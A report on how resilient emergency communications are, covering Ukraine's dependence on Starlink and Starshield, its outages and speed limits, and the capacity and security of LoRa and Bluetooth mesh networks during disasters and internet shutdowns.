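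An attacker would struggle to shoot down 11,000 satellites one by one. Two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect that Russia is developing a weapon that would release hundreds of thousands of dense pellets into Starlink's orbits, according to PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* (2025). The pellets could disable several satellites at once but might also wreck other countries' spacecraft. Analysts who had not seen the intelligence doubted the report, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Starlink in the crosshairs* (2025). Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) discusses the suspected weapon alongside earlier reports that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. Neither weapon is publicly known to have been used against a satellite network. Planners should probably worry first about attacks like the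 one on KA-SAT, which worked and needed only access to a management system on the ground.

### A short test for buyers

Before paying for a satellite service, a buyer should find out who can switch it off. The operator, any reseller and the governments that license them usually can, as can the mobile company in the case of texts from an ordinary phone. When the American regulator first gave Starlink's phone service partial approval, it required transmissions to stop immediately after any substantiated complaint of interference. *Toward EU Sovereignty in Space* (2026) warns that a private operator's commercial interests may override public priorities in a crisis, a problem Ukraine has faced with Starlink. A company can also run out of money, as Iridium's original backers did.

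The buyer should then ask which countries the gateways and control centres are in. Starlink customers can check part of the answer with a traceroute, a standard test that lists the machines a message passes through. The route may change, so one test is not enough. An agency that cannot accept traffic through a particular country needs a contract that rules out routing through it.

A second satellite service is worth buying only if it is likely to survive whatever stops the first.

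| Pair of services | What could stop both |
| --- | --- |
| Starlink dish and Starlink texts from a phone | A decision or fault at SpaceX |
| Mobile service and satellite texts from the same operator | Failure of the operator's core network |
| Starlink and Iridium | Radiation in low orbit, or an order from the US government |
| Starlink and OneWeb | Radiation in low orbit |
| Starlink and a geostationary service | A shared reseller or power supply |

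OneWeb has more than 600 satellites and belongs to Eutelsat, a European company, so using it avoids dependence on SpaceX. But a Eutelsat subsidiary was running the part of KA-SAT that the attacker disabled, so buyers should ask who operates a service as well as who sells it. Amazon's network is not yet ready as an alternative. By mid-November 2026 it had 396 of more than 3,000 planned satellites in orbit, and the rocket carrying the next 40 failed to reach orbit.

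For the water utility, the strongest pair would be a Starlink dish and a geostationary dish from separate suppliers, with an Iridium handset for days when neither dish has power. None of the three could deliver the report if headquarters could receive it only through one email provider and that provider was down.

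## What Ukraine's reliance on Starlink shows

No other country has depended so heavily, for so long, on a single satellite company as Ukraine has on SpaceX since 2022. Russia has jammed Starlink, tried to spy on the devices connected to it and smuggled in terminals for its own troops. But the most widespread interruptions came from faulty SpaceX software and, by most accounts, from limits that someone in the United States deliberately imposed. Civilian planners all depend on a supplier's software and the people who control it, even though few will face Russian jamming.

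### From fallback to main link

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion and the KA-SAT attack. Musk replied within hours that the service was active, and the first truckload of dishes arrived on 28 February. By 2025 Ukraine had received about 50,000 terminals. Poland, the United States and volunteers paid for many of them.

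At first Starlink filled gaps in the civilian network. It connected hospitals and town halls and replaced backhaul where fighting had cut the fibre. Fedorov said that a mobile operator restored service in Irpin, a town outside Kyiv, with a single Starlink terminal. The army then built its daily work around the terminals. Command posts used them to share maps and watch live drone video, which artillery officers used to correct their aim.

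In the terms of a PACE plan, the alternate link had become the primary one, and nothing of similar speed took its old place.

Starlink proved hard to jam. A dish sends and receives in a narrow beam that follows a satellite across the sky, so a jamming signal from the ground reaches it from the side, where it is much less sensitive. In March 2022 Musk said that jamming had blocked some terminals near the fighting for hours at a time and that a software update had bypassed it. Dave Tremper, then in charge of electronic warfare at the Pentagon, said that SpaceX had changed the code within a day of the first reports and that the US military needed to be able to respond as quickly.

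That protection had limits. In May 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Russian jamming had slowed or cut Starlink for Ukrainian units north of Kharkiv just as Russia attacked there. Fedorov said Russia was testing new ways to disrupt the service.

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service described malware that Russian military intelligence had prepared for Ukrainian soldiers' tablets, including a tool for collecting data about connected Starlink terminals. Nobody has publicly reported that Russia gained access to SpaceX's management system, which is the kind of access that let an attacker disable the KA-SAT modems. Starlink's record in Ukraine therefore provides good evidence about jamming but little about what a successful intruder could do.

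### Kherson and Crimea

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including areas near Kherson, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, according to people familiar with the order. Soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones stopped sending pictures and long-range artillery units struggled to find targets. An attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine retook the town later that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

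People often confuse this report with a separate episode near Crimea. According to both Musk and his biographer Walter Isaacson, Starlink had no active coverage off the Crimean coast, and Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson's 2023 biography had originally said that Musk switched coverage off to stop the attack, but Isaacson soon corrected this. Users can plan around an area that has never had coverage, but they need a second system to cope with an order to withdraw coverage during an operation.

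SpaceX also restricted how Ukraine used the service. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had not intended Starlink as a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from controlling drones with it. Two years later Musk wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. He then promised on social media never to do so, but Ukraine had no way to enforce that promise.

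### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, who ran Starlink engineering, attributed the outage to the failure of internal software services that run the core network. The satellites were still in orbit and the dishes had power, but, as in the Rogers outage, equipment at the edge of the network was useless without the core.

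Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink had gone down along the entire front. Crews flew combat missions without video feeds and used attack drones for reconnaissance. They could probably keep flying because many short-range drones take their commands by direct radio from a nearby pilot, so crews lost the video stream to headquarters but not control of the aircraft. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company OCHI gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that the outage showed the risk of commanding troops through cloud services. A second failure that September lasted about half an hour.

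Spare Starlink dishes would not have helped in either outage, because every dish relied on the same core software.

### Shutting out smuggled terminals

SpaceX did not sell Starlink terminals to Russia, but Russian troops obtained them through traders in other countries. The company could not simply switch off service where Russian troops were using them, because both armies had dishes within a few kilometres of each other and the front kept moving.

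The problem grew when Russia put Starlink terminals on drones. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), the Russian unit Rubikon began using video-guided drones in late 2025 to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas. The satellite link let pilots sit far from their targets, and jammers built to block ordinary drone radio links did not affect it.

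SpaceX responded in early 2026 with a speed limit. A satellite network has to track each terminal's approximate location, so its software can also calculate the terminal's speed and cut off service above a set limit. Most accounts put that limit at 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, slower than almost any fixed-wing attack drone. Meduza explains that Ukrainian military terminals kept working at higher speeds because they had access to the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments.

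In February 2026 Ukraine added a whitelist, a register of the terminals allowed to work in the country. Civilians registered their terminals at public service centres, companies online and soldiers through a military system. The government passed the list to SpaceX, which cut off every other terminal in Ukraine, including the occupied areas. The check applied to the device, so a smuggled terminal stopped working even when it was stationary.

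Russian units that had relied on Starlink lost much of their contact with headquarters. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places. An AFP analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February. The institute thought the counterattacks had probably exploited Russia's loss of Starlink.

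The whitelist may not explain the whole effect. Beskrestnov's side benefited from it, so he may have overstated its impact, and Russia's government had begun slowing down Telegram, which its soldiers used heavily, at almost the same time. But Russian military bloggers also complained about losing Starlink, so it is hard to doubt that the effect was serious.

Russian troops went back to handheld and vehicle radios, which kept some units in contact but let Ukrainian listeners intercept conversations and locate transmitters. Stationary command posts had better options, including fibre, dishes aimed at Russian geostationary satellites, and Wi-Fi bridges between masts. Posts that already had the equipment could switch within days, while others had to wait for deliveries and cabling. Assault groups and drones had no close substitute for Starlink, because Russia's planned low-orbit network, Rassvet,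 had only six test satellites in orbit when the whitelist took effect.

Ukrainian hackers calling themselves the 256th Cyber Assault Division said they had tricked Russians trying to get back onto Starlink by setting up fake services on Telegram that offered to put their terminals on the whitelist. By the hackers' count, users sent them 2,420 sets of data on terminals and their locations, along with almost $6,000. Ukrainian officials also warned that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals in the families' names, which could work because a whitelist can confirm that someone registered a terminal but not who is using it.

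### The Starshield limits of October 2026

Starshield is the military-grade version of Starlink and uses the same satellites. The Pentagon is its biggest customer, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals began losing their connections when they moved fast.

Reports of the speed threshold varied. Ukraine's defence ministry gave 160 kilometres per hour, but *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news aggregator h.ua, mentions failures at 110 to 120 and several aborted missions. President Volodymyr Zelensky later gave a range of 130 to 161, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026). Meduza reported that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 on the second day and rose again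 a day later.

A speed limit of 160 kilometres per hour does not affect a stationary dish. Ukrainian forces mostly use Starlink for communications and data, as Cook (2026) points out in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, so most of their traffic could continue. The limit did hamper drones. The Shahed, a propeller-driven Russian attack drone, flies at about 185 kilometres per hour, so an interceptor held to 160 would fall another four kilometres behind it every ten minutes. Russia's newer jet-powered models are much faster. A Ukrainian attack drone that used to fly at 320 kilometres per hour would need 75 minutes instead of 38 to reach a target 200 kilometres away, which gives Russian gunners about twice as long to shoot it down.

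Zelensky blamed the limit for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations. But the attacks were also growing, which makes the limit's effect hard to isolate. Cook reports that Russia was on course to launch 12 times as many jet-powered drones in November as in August. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had harmed civilians more.

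### Who gave the order

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. President Donald Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had also been told that the White House made the decision.

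The Wall Street Journal's sources instead said that Musk had ordered the slowdown, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026), and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gives a similar account. Both versions could be true if someone in the White House asked for the slowdown and Musk agreed. The Journal reported that Trump and Musk discussed the decision afterwards, and some of its sources said the two men had also spoken beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026).

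Everyone denied responsibility on the record. UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026) reports the fullest denial, from Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

| Who | When | Account | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | 14 October | He made no such decision and did not believe Musk had | h.ua |
| Musk | 14–15 October | The US government controls Starshield, so the military or the president sets any limits | The Straits Times |
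| Rubio | 17 October | Nobody in the White House ordered a slowdown, and Ukraine has no access to Starshield | UNN |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | 20 October | Washington gave no order, but the provider may make such decisions under its terms of service | h.ua |
| SpaceX | November | No restrictions are in place, and any problem is technical | Cook |

The White House also called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Republican Senator Thom Tillis announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's part in it.

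These accounts disagree even about which product Ukraine was using. By Musk's account, the decision would be the government's if Ukraine's terminals were on Starshield, while by Hegseth's it would be SpaceX's if they were on ordinary Starlink. Rubio said Ukraine had only asked for Starshield, for strikes deep inside Russia. But a senior Ukrainian diplomat said in November that Ukraine already had a Starshield contract with the US government that would expire in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

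Musk added to the confusion by accusing Kyiv of using the civilian system for lethal attacks, a "loophole" he said was now closed. Zelensky replied that Ukraine used Starshield against Russians, but defensively, on its own territory (Fornusek, 2026, *Zelensky pushes back against Musk, says Ukraine uses Starshield to defend itself*).

Ukraine may have been using ordinary terminals with a military exemption from the speed limit imposed earlier in the year, and someone may have narrowed or withdrawn that exemption. This would explain most of what happened. The brief drop was to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour, which is close to the earlier limit. Nobody has published a document that confirms this explanation, and it would not settle who made the decision.

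### Restored, limited or working as intended

Statements about repairs also conflicted. Trump said the restrictions had been lifted, but Ukrainian forces were still having trouble on 23 October, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims, defence officials say* (2026). The next day, Zelensky announced that the systems were working at their previous speeds.

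Less than three weeks later, Zelensky said the limits were back, Euronews' *Zelenskyy* (2026) reported on 12 November. He described disruption along more than 700 miles of front and called it systematic. SpaceX told Axios that this was false and that the company had changed nothing, according to Cook's *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (2026). The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026) reports that he repeated the claim on 13 November. Two soldiers also told Cook a few days later that the limits were hampering operations inside Ukraine.

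By late November, Ukrainian accounts had become more specific. *Головне з інтерв’ю Президента України Володимира Зеленського для BBC*, a summary by Ukraine's national security council (РНБО), reported that service was normal on government-held land but still limited over occupied territory. Military sources quoted in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) said the limits had caused heavy losses of medium-range strike drones and forced commanders to cancel some missions. The limits would still hamper interceptors if crews had to start chasing a Russian drone before it crossed the front, and operators told the BBC that some Shaheds were now getting deeper into Ukraine. Asked who was politically responsible, Zelensky said he did not know and compared the search for an answer to ping-pong (Goncharova, 2026, *Starshield restrictions still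 hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*).

On 2 December Rubio said he had checked Starlink in Ukraine the evening before and it was working as intended. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that speed limits remained, according to h.ua's *США й Україна розійшлися в оцінці роботи Starlink* (2026). Both could be right if the speed limits were deliberate. Rubio also said that the Starshield contracts were not final and that the system was not operating in Ukraine. On 6 December, RT's *Зеленский заявил о сохраняющихся ограничениях доступа ВСУ к Starshield* (2026) reported an interview in which Zelensky was still complaining of restricted access. RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicizing the quarrel, but its report matches what Sybiha said.

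To a drone pilot, a deliberate limit on the connection looks just like a fault. The best evidence of a deliberate limit is a connection that repeatedly drops at the same speed over the same area and returns when the vehicle slows down. An agency that suspects a limit can check for this pattern by logging the time, place and speed of every failure and comparing the log with one from a stationary dish.

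### The search for a substitute

Ukraine has been looking for alternatives since at least early 2025, when Reuters reported that American negotiators in talks over Ukrainian minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied the report. That April, Eutelsat said Germany was paying for its OneWeb service in Ukraine, but OneWeb had fewer than 1,000 terminals there, about 2% as many as Starlink. OneWeb dishes also cost more and are harder to carry. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², is not due until around 2030.

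Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX grew further in November 2025, when Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, began letting customers text from ordinary phones through Starlink satellites.

Ukraine's Starshield contract ends around mid-2027. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Seeks New Starshield Deal Before Contract Expires Around Mid-2027* (2026), the Ukrainian envoy Denys Sienik wants early talks because a replacement would take time.

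Ukraine could replace parts of Starlink sooner by using different systems for different jobs. Headquarters that stay in one place can use fibre, with OneWeb as a backup. Interceptors that defend cities could use radio masts. The line-of-sight formula for VHF and UHF gives a 30-metre mast a maximum range of about 150 kilometres to a drone flying at 1,000 metres, and about 63 kilometres to one flying at 100 metres. Hills, jamming and weak transmitters would shorten both distances considerably, so the army would need many masts and a network to join them. Strike drones over occupied land are the hardest case, because Ukraine cannot put masts there.

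### Lessons for a civilian catastrophe

Civilian emergency services face the same risk of technical failure as Ukraine's military. Neither the war nor an attacker caused Starlink's July 2025 outage, and it would have disconnected a hospital's dish as surely as a brigade's. It lasted two and a half hours, which is longer than many emergency messages can wait, so staff need to know which ones to move to a second link first.

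SpaceX's control over Starlink is also a risk for utilities and emergency services elsewhere, though a milder one than in Ukraine. SpaceX is unlikely to accuse a water utility of using Starlink as a weapon, but it can still enforce its terms, change its prices or stop serving an area. A buyer should ask for a written commitment that covers notice of changes, use in other countries and use in motion. For example, an ambulance service could work with a Starlink speed limit of 160 kilometres per hour on the road, but not 60, and its helicopters would need a limit above 160.

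American authorities would have little reason to restrict responders' use of Starlink after a hurricane at home. An emergency agency in another country has less protection, because a trade dispute or a quarrel between leaders could affect its service, and Ukraine's experience suggests that it might never learn who made the decision. Governments might also restrict satellite traffic to contain an AI system that was spreading through computer networks. Emergency services would need to have an exemption in advance and a phone number for someone who could restore their access.

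The controls create another risk. SpaceX's software can select terminals by area, identity and speed, so a human or AI intruder who controlled it could cut off one country's responders while everyone else's service continued. No such attack is publicly known, but the events of 2022 and 2026 show how much damage a selective restriction can do even when the satellites and dishes are intact.

Identity checks are harder to transfer from war to disaster response, where an unknown terminal usually belongs to someone who is trying to help. After Hurricane Helene, relief teams brought Starlink kits into the mountains from elsewhere. A strict whitelist would have blocked those kits unless somebody could register them on the spot. An agency that adopts a whitelist should register spare terminals beforehand and give local staff a way to add others by radio. It should also tell users how genuine registration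 works, because people cut off from a service they need are likely to give their details to anyone who offers to reconnect them.

The main drawback of radio for the Russian troops was that the enemy could listen. This matters much less in a flooded town, where rescuers usually want as many people as possible to hear that a bridge is out. Civilians can therefore use simple voice radio in conditions where soldiers would risk their lives by transmitting, although medical details and the location of scarce supplies may still need protection.

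The lesson that applies most directly to the water utility is the lack of a substitute for Starlink. The Russian army lost Starlink in days and could not build an equivalent in weeks, and Ukraine still had no other link for its drones despite years of warning. Both had kept finding new uses for Starlink because it was fast and cheap, and each new use made it harder to give up. The utility could become dependent in the same way if its engineers began using Starlink for video and remote control at the pumping stations instead of only for the 500-character report. It can check for this by switching off the dish for a day every few months, with staff on site in case of trouble, and listing every task that stops.

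## Sending local messages through mesh networks

A mesh network runs on its users' own devices, so no company like SpaceX can slow or withdraw the service. The devices are cheap and most need no licence. But each device covers only a short distance, and every relayed copy of a message takes up airtime that other people need. Meshes therefore work best for short texts within a town or a crowd.

### How a message crosses the mesh

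Suppose a water utility gives its staff small LoRa radios running Meshtastic, free software for sending text messages. LoRa, short for "long range", sends slow, low-power signals on frequencies that anyone may use. An engineer at a treatment works wants to message headquarters across town, which is too far away for a direct link.

1. The engineer types the message on a phone, which passes it to the radio over Bluetooth. The radio adds an identifying number and a hop limit of three, waits for the channel to fall quiet and transmits.
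2. Radios at a nearby school and on a more distant water tower receive the message. The weaker signal at the tower suggests that it is farther away, so its radio waits less before repeating. It lowers the hop limit to two and transmits.
3. The school's radio hears the tower's copy and cancels its own.
4. Headquarters receives the tower's copy. Any radio that hears the same number again ignores it.

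In plain flooding, every device repeats every new message. Meshtastic's *Mesh Broadcast Algorithm* describes "managed flooding", in which a radio stays silent if it hears another radio repeat the message first. This method needs no map of the network, so it keeps working when people move or a radio fails. If the sender's radio hears nobody repeat a group message, it sends the message again, up to a total of three transmissions. Hearing a repeat proves only that some radio passed the message on. A direct message to one person gives better confirmation, because the recipient's radio sends back an acknowledgement.

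Two of Meshtastic's lead developers, TheBentern and GUVWAF, acknowledge that flooding is not very efficient. Since version 2.6, the software has flooded the first direct message to a contact and recorded which neighbour relayed it successfully. Only that neighbour repeats later messages to the contact. If the neighbour stops responding, the sender floods the message on its last attempt.

MeshCore, a rival system, relies more on chosen routes. Its lead firmware developer explains in *MeshCore Philosophy* that only repeaters, usually at fixed, high sites, relay messages (Powell, 2025). The first message floods through the repeaters, and the recipient's acknowledgement returns the route that later messages follow. Handheld radios don't add traffic by repeating messages, but a group has to install repeaters before the disaster. Powell says it is still unclear how large a MeshCore network can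 grow.

Sending messages along chosen routes can use much less airtime than flooding. *A Position- and Energy-Aware Routing Strategy for Subterranean LoRa Mesh Networks* (2025) simulated an underground network with 17 sending devices and found that the network could carry 185% more traffic with chosen routes than with flooding. The advantage shrinks when people move around, because their radios have to keep finding new routes.

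Both methods need a chain of working devices at the moment of sending. If there is a gap, a phone can store the message until its owner walks within range of another phone, which Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2025) call "store-carry-forward" in *Distributed Accountability in Democracy*. When two phones meet, they compare lists of the messages they hold and copy over any that are missing. Delivery then depends on people's movements. According to *FoSAM* (2026), one such system, Moby, is meant for messages that take days or weeks to arrive. That delay could be acceptable for news that someone is safe, but not for a call for an ambulance.

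In *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests*, Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026) simulated 100 phones, each sending one message a minute to a group. They compared a method in which every phone copied its messages to every phone it met with one in which nearby phones formed clusters whose leaders passed messages between clusters. During a simulated march, copying to every phone reached an average of 12 of the 24 recipients, compared with 6 using cluster leaders, but it required nearly 16 times as many packets.

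These results assumed that each phone could store only about 200 messages, and delivery fell sharply once that space was full. With 100 times more storage, the group-leader method reached almost everyone in most scenarios. The exception was a thinly spread blockade, where it reached between 18 and 19 of the 24, probably because some phones were out of range of all the others. Copying to everyone could not be tested with the larger storage because the computers took too long.

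### LoRa, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi

| | LoRa radios | Bluetooth between phones | Wi-Fi mesh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of one hop | Roughly 1 to 4 km, more from high ground | Under 100 m | Under 100 m between ordinary devices |
| Speed | About 1,000 bits per second on Meshtastic's default setting | Up to hundreds of thousands of bits per second | Often tens of megabits per second |
| Power | Under 1 watt | The phone's battery | Several watts per router |
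| Number of users | Dozens if busy, over 1,000 if most are quiet | Dozens to a few thousand, by design | Thousands in simulations |

Sending the three-megabyte photograph from the traffic budget at LoRa's default speed would take more than six hours, even without relays. Meshtastic does not carry photographs, and a single message can hold a little over 200 characters.

A LoRa user can trade speed for range by raising the spreading factor. Each step up doubles the time the radio takes to send each symbol, so receivers can pick out weaker signals but messages take almost twice as long. *Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (2026) tested eight Meshtastic settings by connecting radios through devices that weakened the signal. The fastest settings failed once the loss reached 110 to 120 decibels, while the slowest still worked at 180. The 180-decibel figure is probably too high,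 since the radio chip's rated maximum is about 170 and some signal may have leaked around the equipment.

The gain was much smaller on the streets of Zürich, where Khamaisi, Kamer and colleagues carried up to nine Meshtastic radios away from a fixed one (*Bridging Technical Capability and User Accessibility*, 2025).

| Frequency and setting | Greatest distance | Messages delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
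| 868 MHz, default (LongFast) | 1,274 m | 92% |
| 868 MHz, faster (ShortFast) | 786 m | 59% |
| 433 MHz, default (LongFast) | 576 m | 41% |
| 433 MHz, faster (ShortFast) | 281 m | 51% |

The best result took more than one hop. Direct links seem to have ended at about 850 metres, and messages arrived through relays at longer distances. More than 30 other people's radios were also using the default channel and may have helped.

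Height matters more than the choice of setting. In *A Meshtastic-based LoRa Mesh System for Smart Campus Applications*, Garzon Andosilla and Rugeles (2026) linked a Colombian university to a hilltop 2.47 kilometres away and 68 metres higher. The signal was easily readable on the hilltop but very weak on the road below, at less than half the distance. They counted the packets that arrived but not those sent, so the delivery rate is unknown.

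Reticulum is a more general system that can combine LoRa with VHF packet radio, microwave links and other equipment. Its developers give a range of about 15 kilometres and a speed of 5,400 bits per second for their reference LoRa set-up, though that range would need a much clearer path than most city streets offer. Reticulum's message software, LXMF, can leave messages at a storage node for recipients who are out of range. Powell considers Reticulum more capable than MeshCore but too demanding for the smallest devices.

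The great advantage of Bluetooth apps is that they need no extra equipment. Bitchat floods messages from phone to phone, Bridgefy also relays them over Bluetooth, and Briar can use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Estimates of how many people such a network can serve vary widely. *BUBBLE-BLUE a multihop private network based on Bluetooth* (2025) describes a design for up to about 50 people. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) models a network that supports 200 users in a very pessimistic case and more than 3,000 in a realistic one.

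Wi-Fi has the most capacity. *Scalable Routing in a City-Scale Wi-Fi Network for Disaster Recovery* (2025) proposes linking the wireless devices already inside buildings and using a street map to choose routes. It reports simulations of this approach in 60 city regions. The devices would need special software and electricity. In the Iberian blackout, household Wi-Fi stopped working when the power went out.

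A mesh could send messages beyond a town by passing them to another kind of link, such as the HF radio in Al-Nuaimi's design for Pacific islands.

### How many people can share a channel

Suppose 100 people within range of one another each send a message every ten minutes. Each transmission lasts 0.6 seconds, long enough for about 30 characters at Meshtastic's default speed. The mesh transmits each message five times, including relays. In ten minutes, transmissions total 100 × 5 × 0.6 = 300 seconds out of 600, an offered load of 50%.

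In the simplest random-access model, called pure ALOHA, each device transmits whenever it has something to send, and any overlap destroys both packets. If each packet lasts 0.6 seconds, it survives only if no other packet starts while it is being sent or in the 0.6 seconds before. With 500 transmissions in 600 seconds, an average of one starts in any 1.2-second period, so a packet's chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

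When the packets sent add up to half the available airtime, 37% of them survive, so useful packets take up 18% of the channel's capacity, the maximum in this model. If everyone doubled their messages, only 14% of packets would survive and fewer would arrive in total. This could easily happen in an emergency, when people resend messages that got no reply.

The extra copies help. If collisions were independent, someone in range of all five transmissions would receive at least one about 90% of the time. But collisions are not independent, because the radios that hear a message all try to repeat it at about the same moment. SARwiki's *Broadcast in Wireless multi-hop Networks* calculates that when six or more devices hear the same broadcast, there is over an 80% chance that every one of them has to compete with another to repeat it.

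Listening before sending greatly reduces these collisions. If a radio needs 30 milliseconds to detect another's signal, two packets collide only when they start within 30 milliseconds of each other, and about 95% of packets avoid a collision at the same load. Meshtastic radios also wait a random time after the channel goes quiet, and longer when traffic is heavy, so that they don't all start sending at once.

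The 95% figure assumes that every radio can hear all the others. Two radios on opposite sides of a hill may not hear each other, so they may transmit at the same time and cause a relay on top to lose both messages. A real mesh will usually fall between 37% and 95%. *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (2026) cites 80% delivery in Meshtastic deployments and a practical limit of 50 to 80 nodes. In *MeshRoute*, Simon reports 51% delivery for managed flooding in a simulation of 500 nodes, although he is promoting a rival method.

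Two large gatherings in August 2025 seem to contradict those limits, but both used specially adapted software. Attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas reported seeing more than 2,000 Meshtastic nodes, according to Meshtastic's *That one time at DEF CON!*. Cohen counted 1,606 nodes at the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert and knew of almost no lost packets (*Meshtastic Meets Burning Man*).

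However, most of these nodes were quiet. On the busiest day at Burning Man, Cohen's data showed 1,189 text messages, fewer than one per node. By comparison, the 100 people in the capacity example would send 14,400 a day. The festival shows that a mesh can include many radios, but not that their users could all send requests for help within the same hour.

His data also showed 28,817 packets that day, about 24 for every text message. Besides messages, radios send their names, positions and battery levels. Meshtastic automatically reduces this background traffic in meshes of more than 40 nodes, and now turns off position and battery reports by default.

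Cohen concluded that Meshtastic was not ready for the relief group he was advising. Storms knocked out relays on tall structures, leaving some camps with one relay instead of the five they had planned. The iPhone app sometimes froze for minutes, and people without a radio could not use a volunteer's radio to send messages under their own names. His own four nodes did run for a week on batteries and solar power.

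The channel could carry the utility's reports if all 50 sites were in one town. Each 500-character report would need three packets of about 1.7 seconds each. If each packet were transmitted five times, the reports would take about 21 minutes of airtime every four hours, or 9%. They would still share the channel with any residents who chose the default settings, so the utility should use its own frequency.

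### Internet shutdowns

Schmidheiser and Radenkovic report that Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 271 government-ordered internet shutdowns in 2025. News stories about mesh apps in shutdowns usually give the number of downloads, which does not show whether anyone sent a message. Nobody has published a count of messages delivered in any of the shutdowns below.

Uganda's regulator suspended internet access on 13 January 2026, two days before an election, and the shutdown lasted just over four days (Internet Society, 2026). By 14 January, the research firm Apptopia had counted more than 28,000 Bitchat downloads there since the start of the year (Varghese, Singh and Soni, 2026). Torpey reports in *Jack Dorsey’s Bitchat Sees Downloads Spike in Uganda Over Internet Shutdown Worries* that one of the app's developers had already claimed hundreds of thousands of installations on Android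 alone. Copies obtained outside the app stores might explain part of the gap. Even at the higher figure, only about 1% of the population would have had the app, and most users outside a crowd would have had no other user within Bluetooth range.

Iran shut down its internet that same month, and Bitchat use there more than tripled, according to People Daily's *Internet shutdown pushes Ugandans to offline messaging app*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, says people used it "with some success" but gives no details. During another blackout in March, The National (2026) reported that the app seemed to help people in densely populated areas, but also quoted technology analyst Benedict Evans, who had doubted that Bluetooth had enough range.

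The best account of the messages people actually sent comes from Delhi, where India's government cut mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of a student protest in July 2026. In Azim's *Cost of Access*, students said they had used Bluetooth apps to find friends and to report where the police were and where to charge a phone. Another student said that protesters, some of whom had downloaded the app in advance, also passed on requests for an ambulance. These accounts come from a few people for whom the apps worked, and nobody recorded how many messages failed.

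Bitchat had about 65,000 downloads across India in the week to 24 July, nearly all of its total for the month. Most of those users were probably far from the protest, since the shutdown covered only about seven square kilometres. The government also ordered the software site GitHub to remove Bitchat's files. That could stop new users from downloading the app from GitHub, but it would not disable copies already on phones. Planners should have staff install and test a mesh app while the internet works. Ordinary text messages may still go through if the government has cut only mobile data.

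There is less evidence about the use of LoRa in shutdowns. DW's *Could 'mesh networks' help overcome state internet blocks?* (2026) reports many Meshtastic nodes near the front in Ukraine but says it is unclear whether activists under authoritarian governments use such networks. Any who do have good reason to hide it, because the authorities can locate a transmitter even if they can't read its messages, and owning one may be a crime.

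### Security flaws and fixes

Bridgefy became popular with protesters before its security was adequate. Khamaisi and colleagues report that independent audits found outsiders could track users and read and forge messages. In 2020, the company adopted the encryption used by the messaging app Signal, but researchers broke Bridgefy's security again two years later. Anyone considering the app should ask for a recent outside audit that retested those flaws.

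Bitchat's first version, released in July 2025, also had weak security, and a researcher soon found that an attacker could pose as a user's trusted contact. Private messages now use Noise, an established method for setting up encrypted connections. Anyone in range with the app can still read public messages.

Meshtastic encrypts group channels with a key that all members share. The default channel's key is public, so anyone with a radio can read messages on that channel, contrary to DW's claim that outsiders cannot intercept mesh messages. A private key keeps strangers out but does not identify the sender. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) explains that joining a channel proves only that a device has the key.

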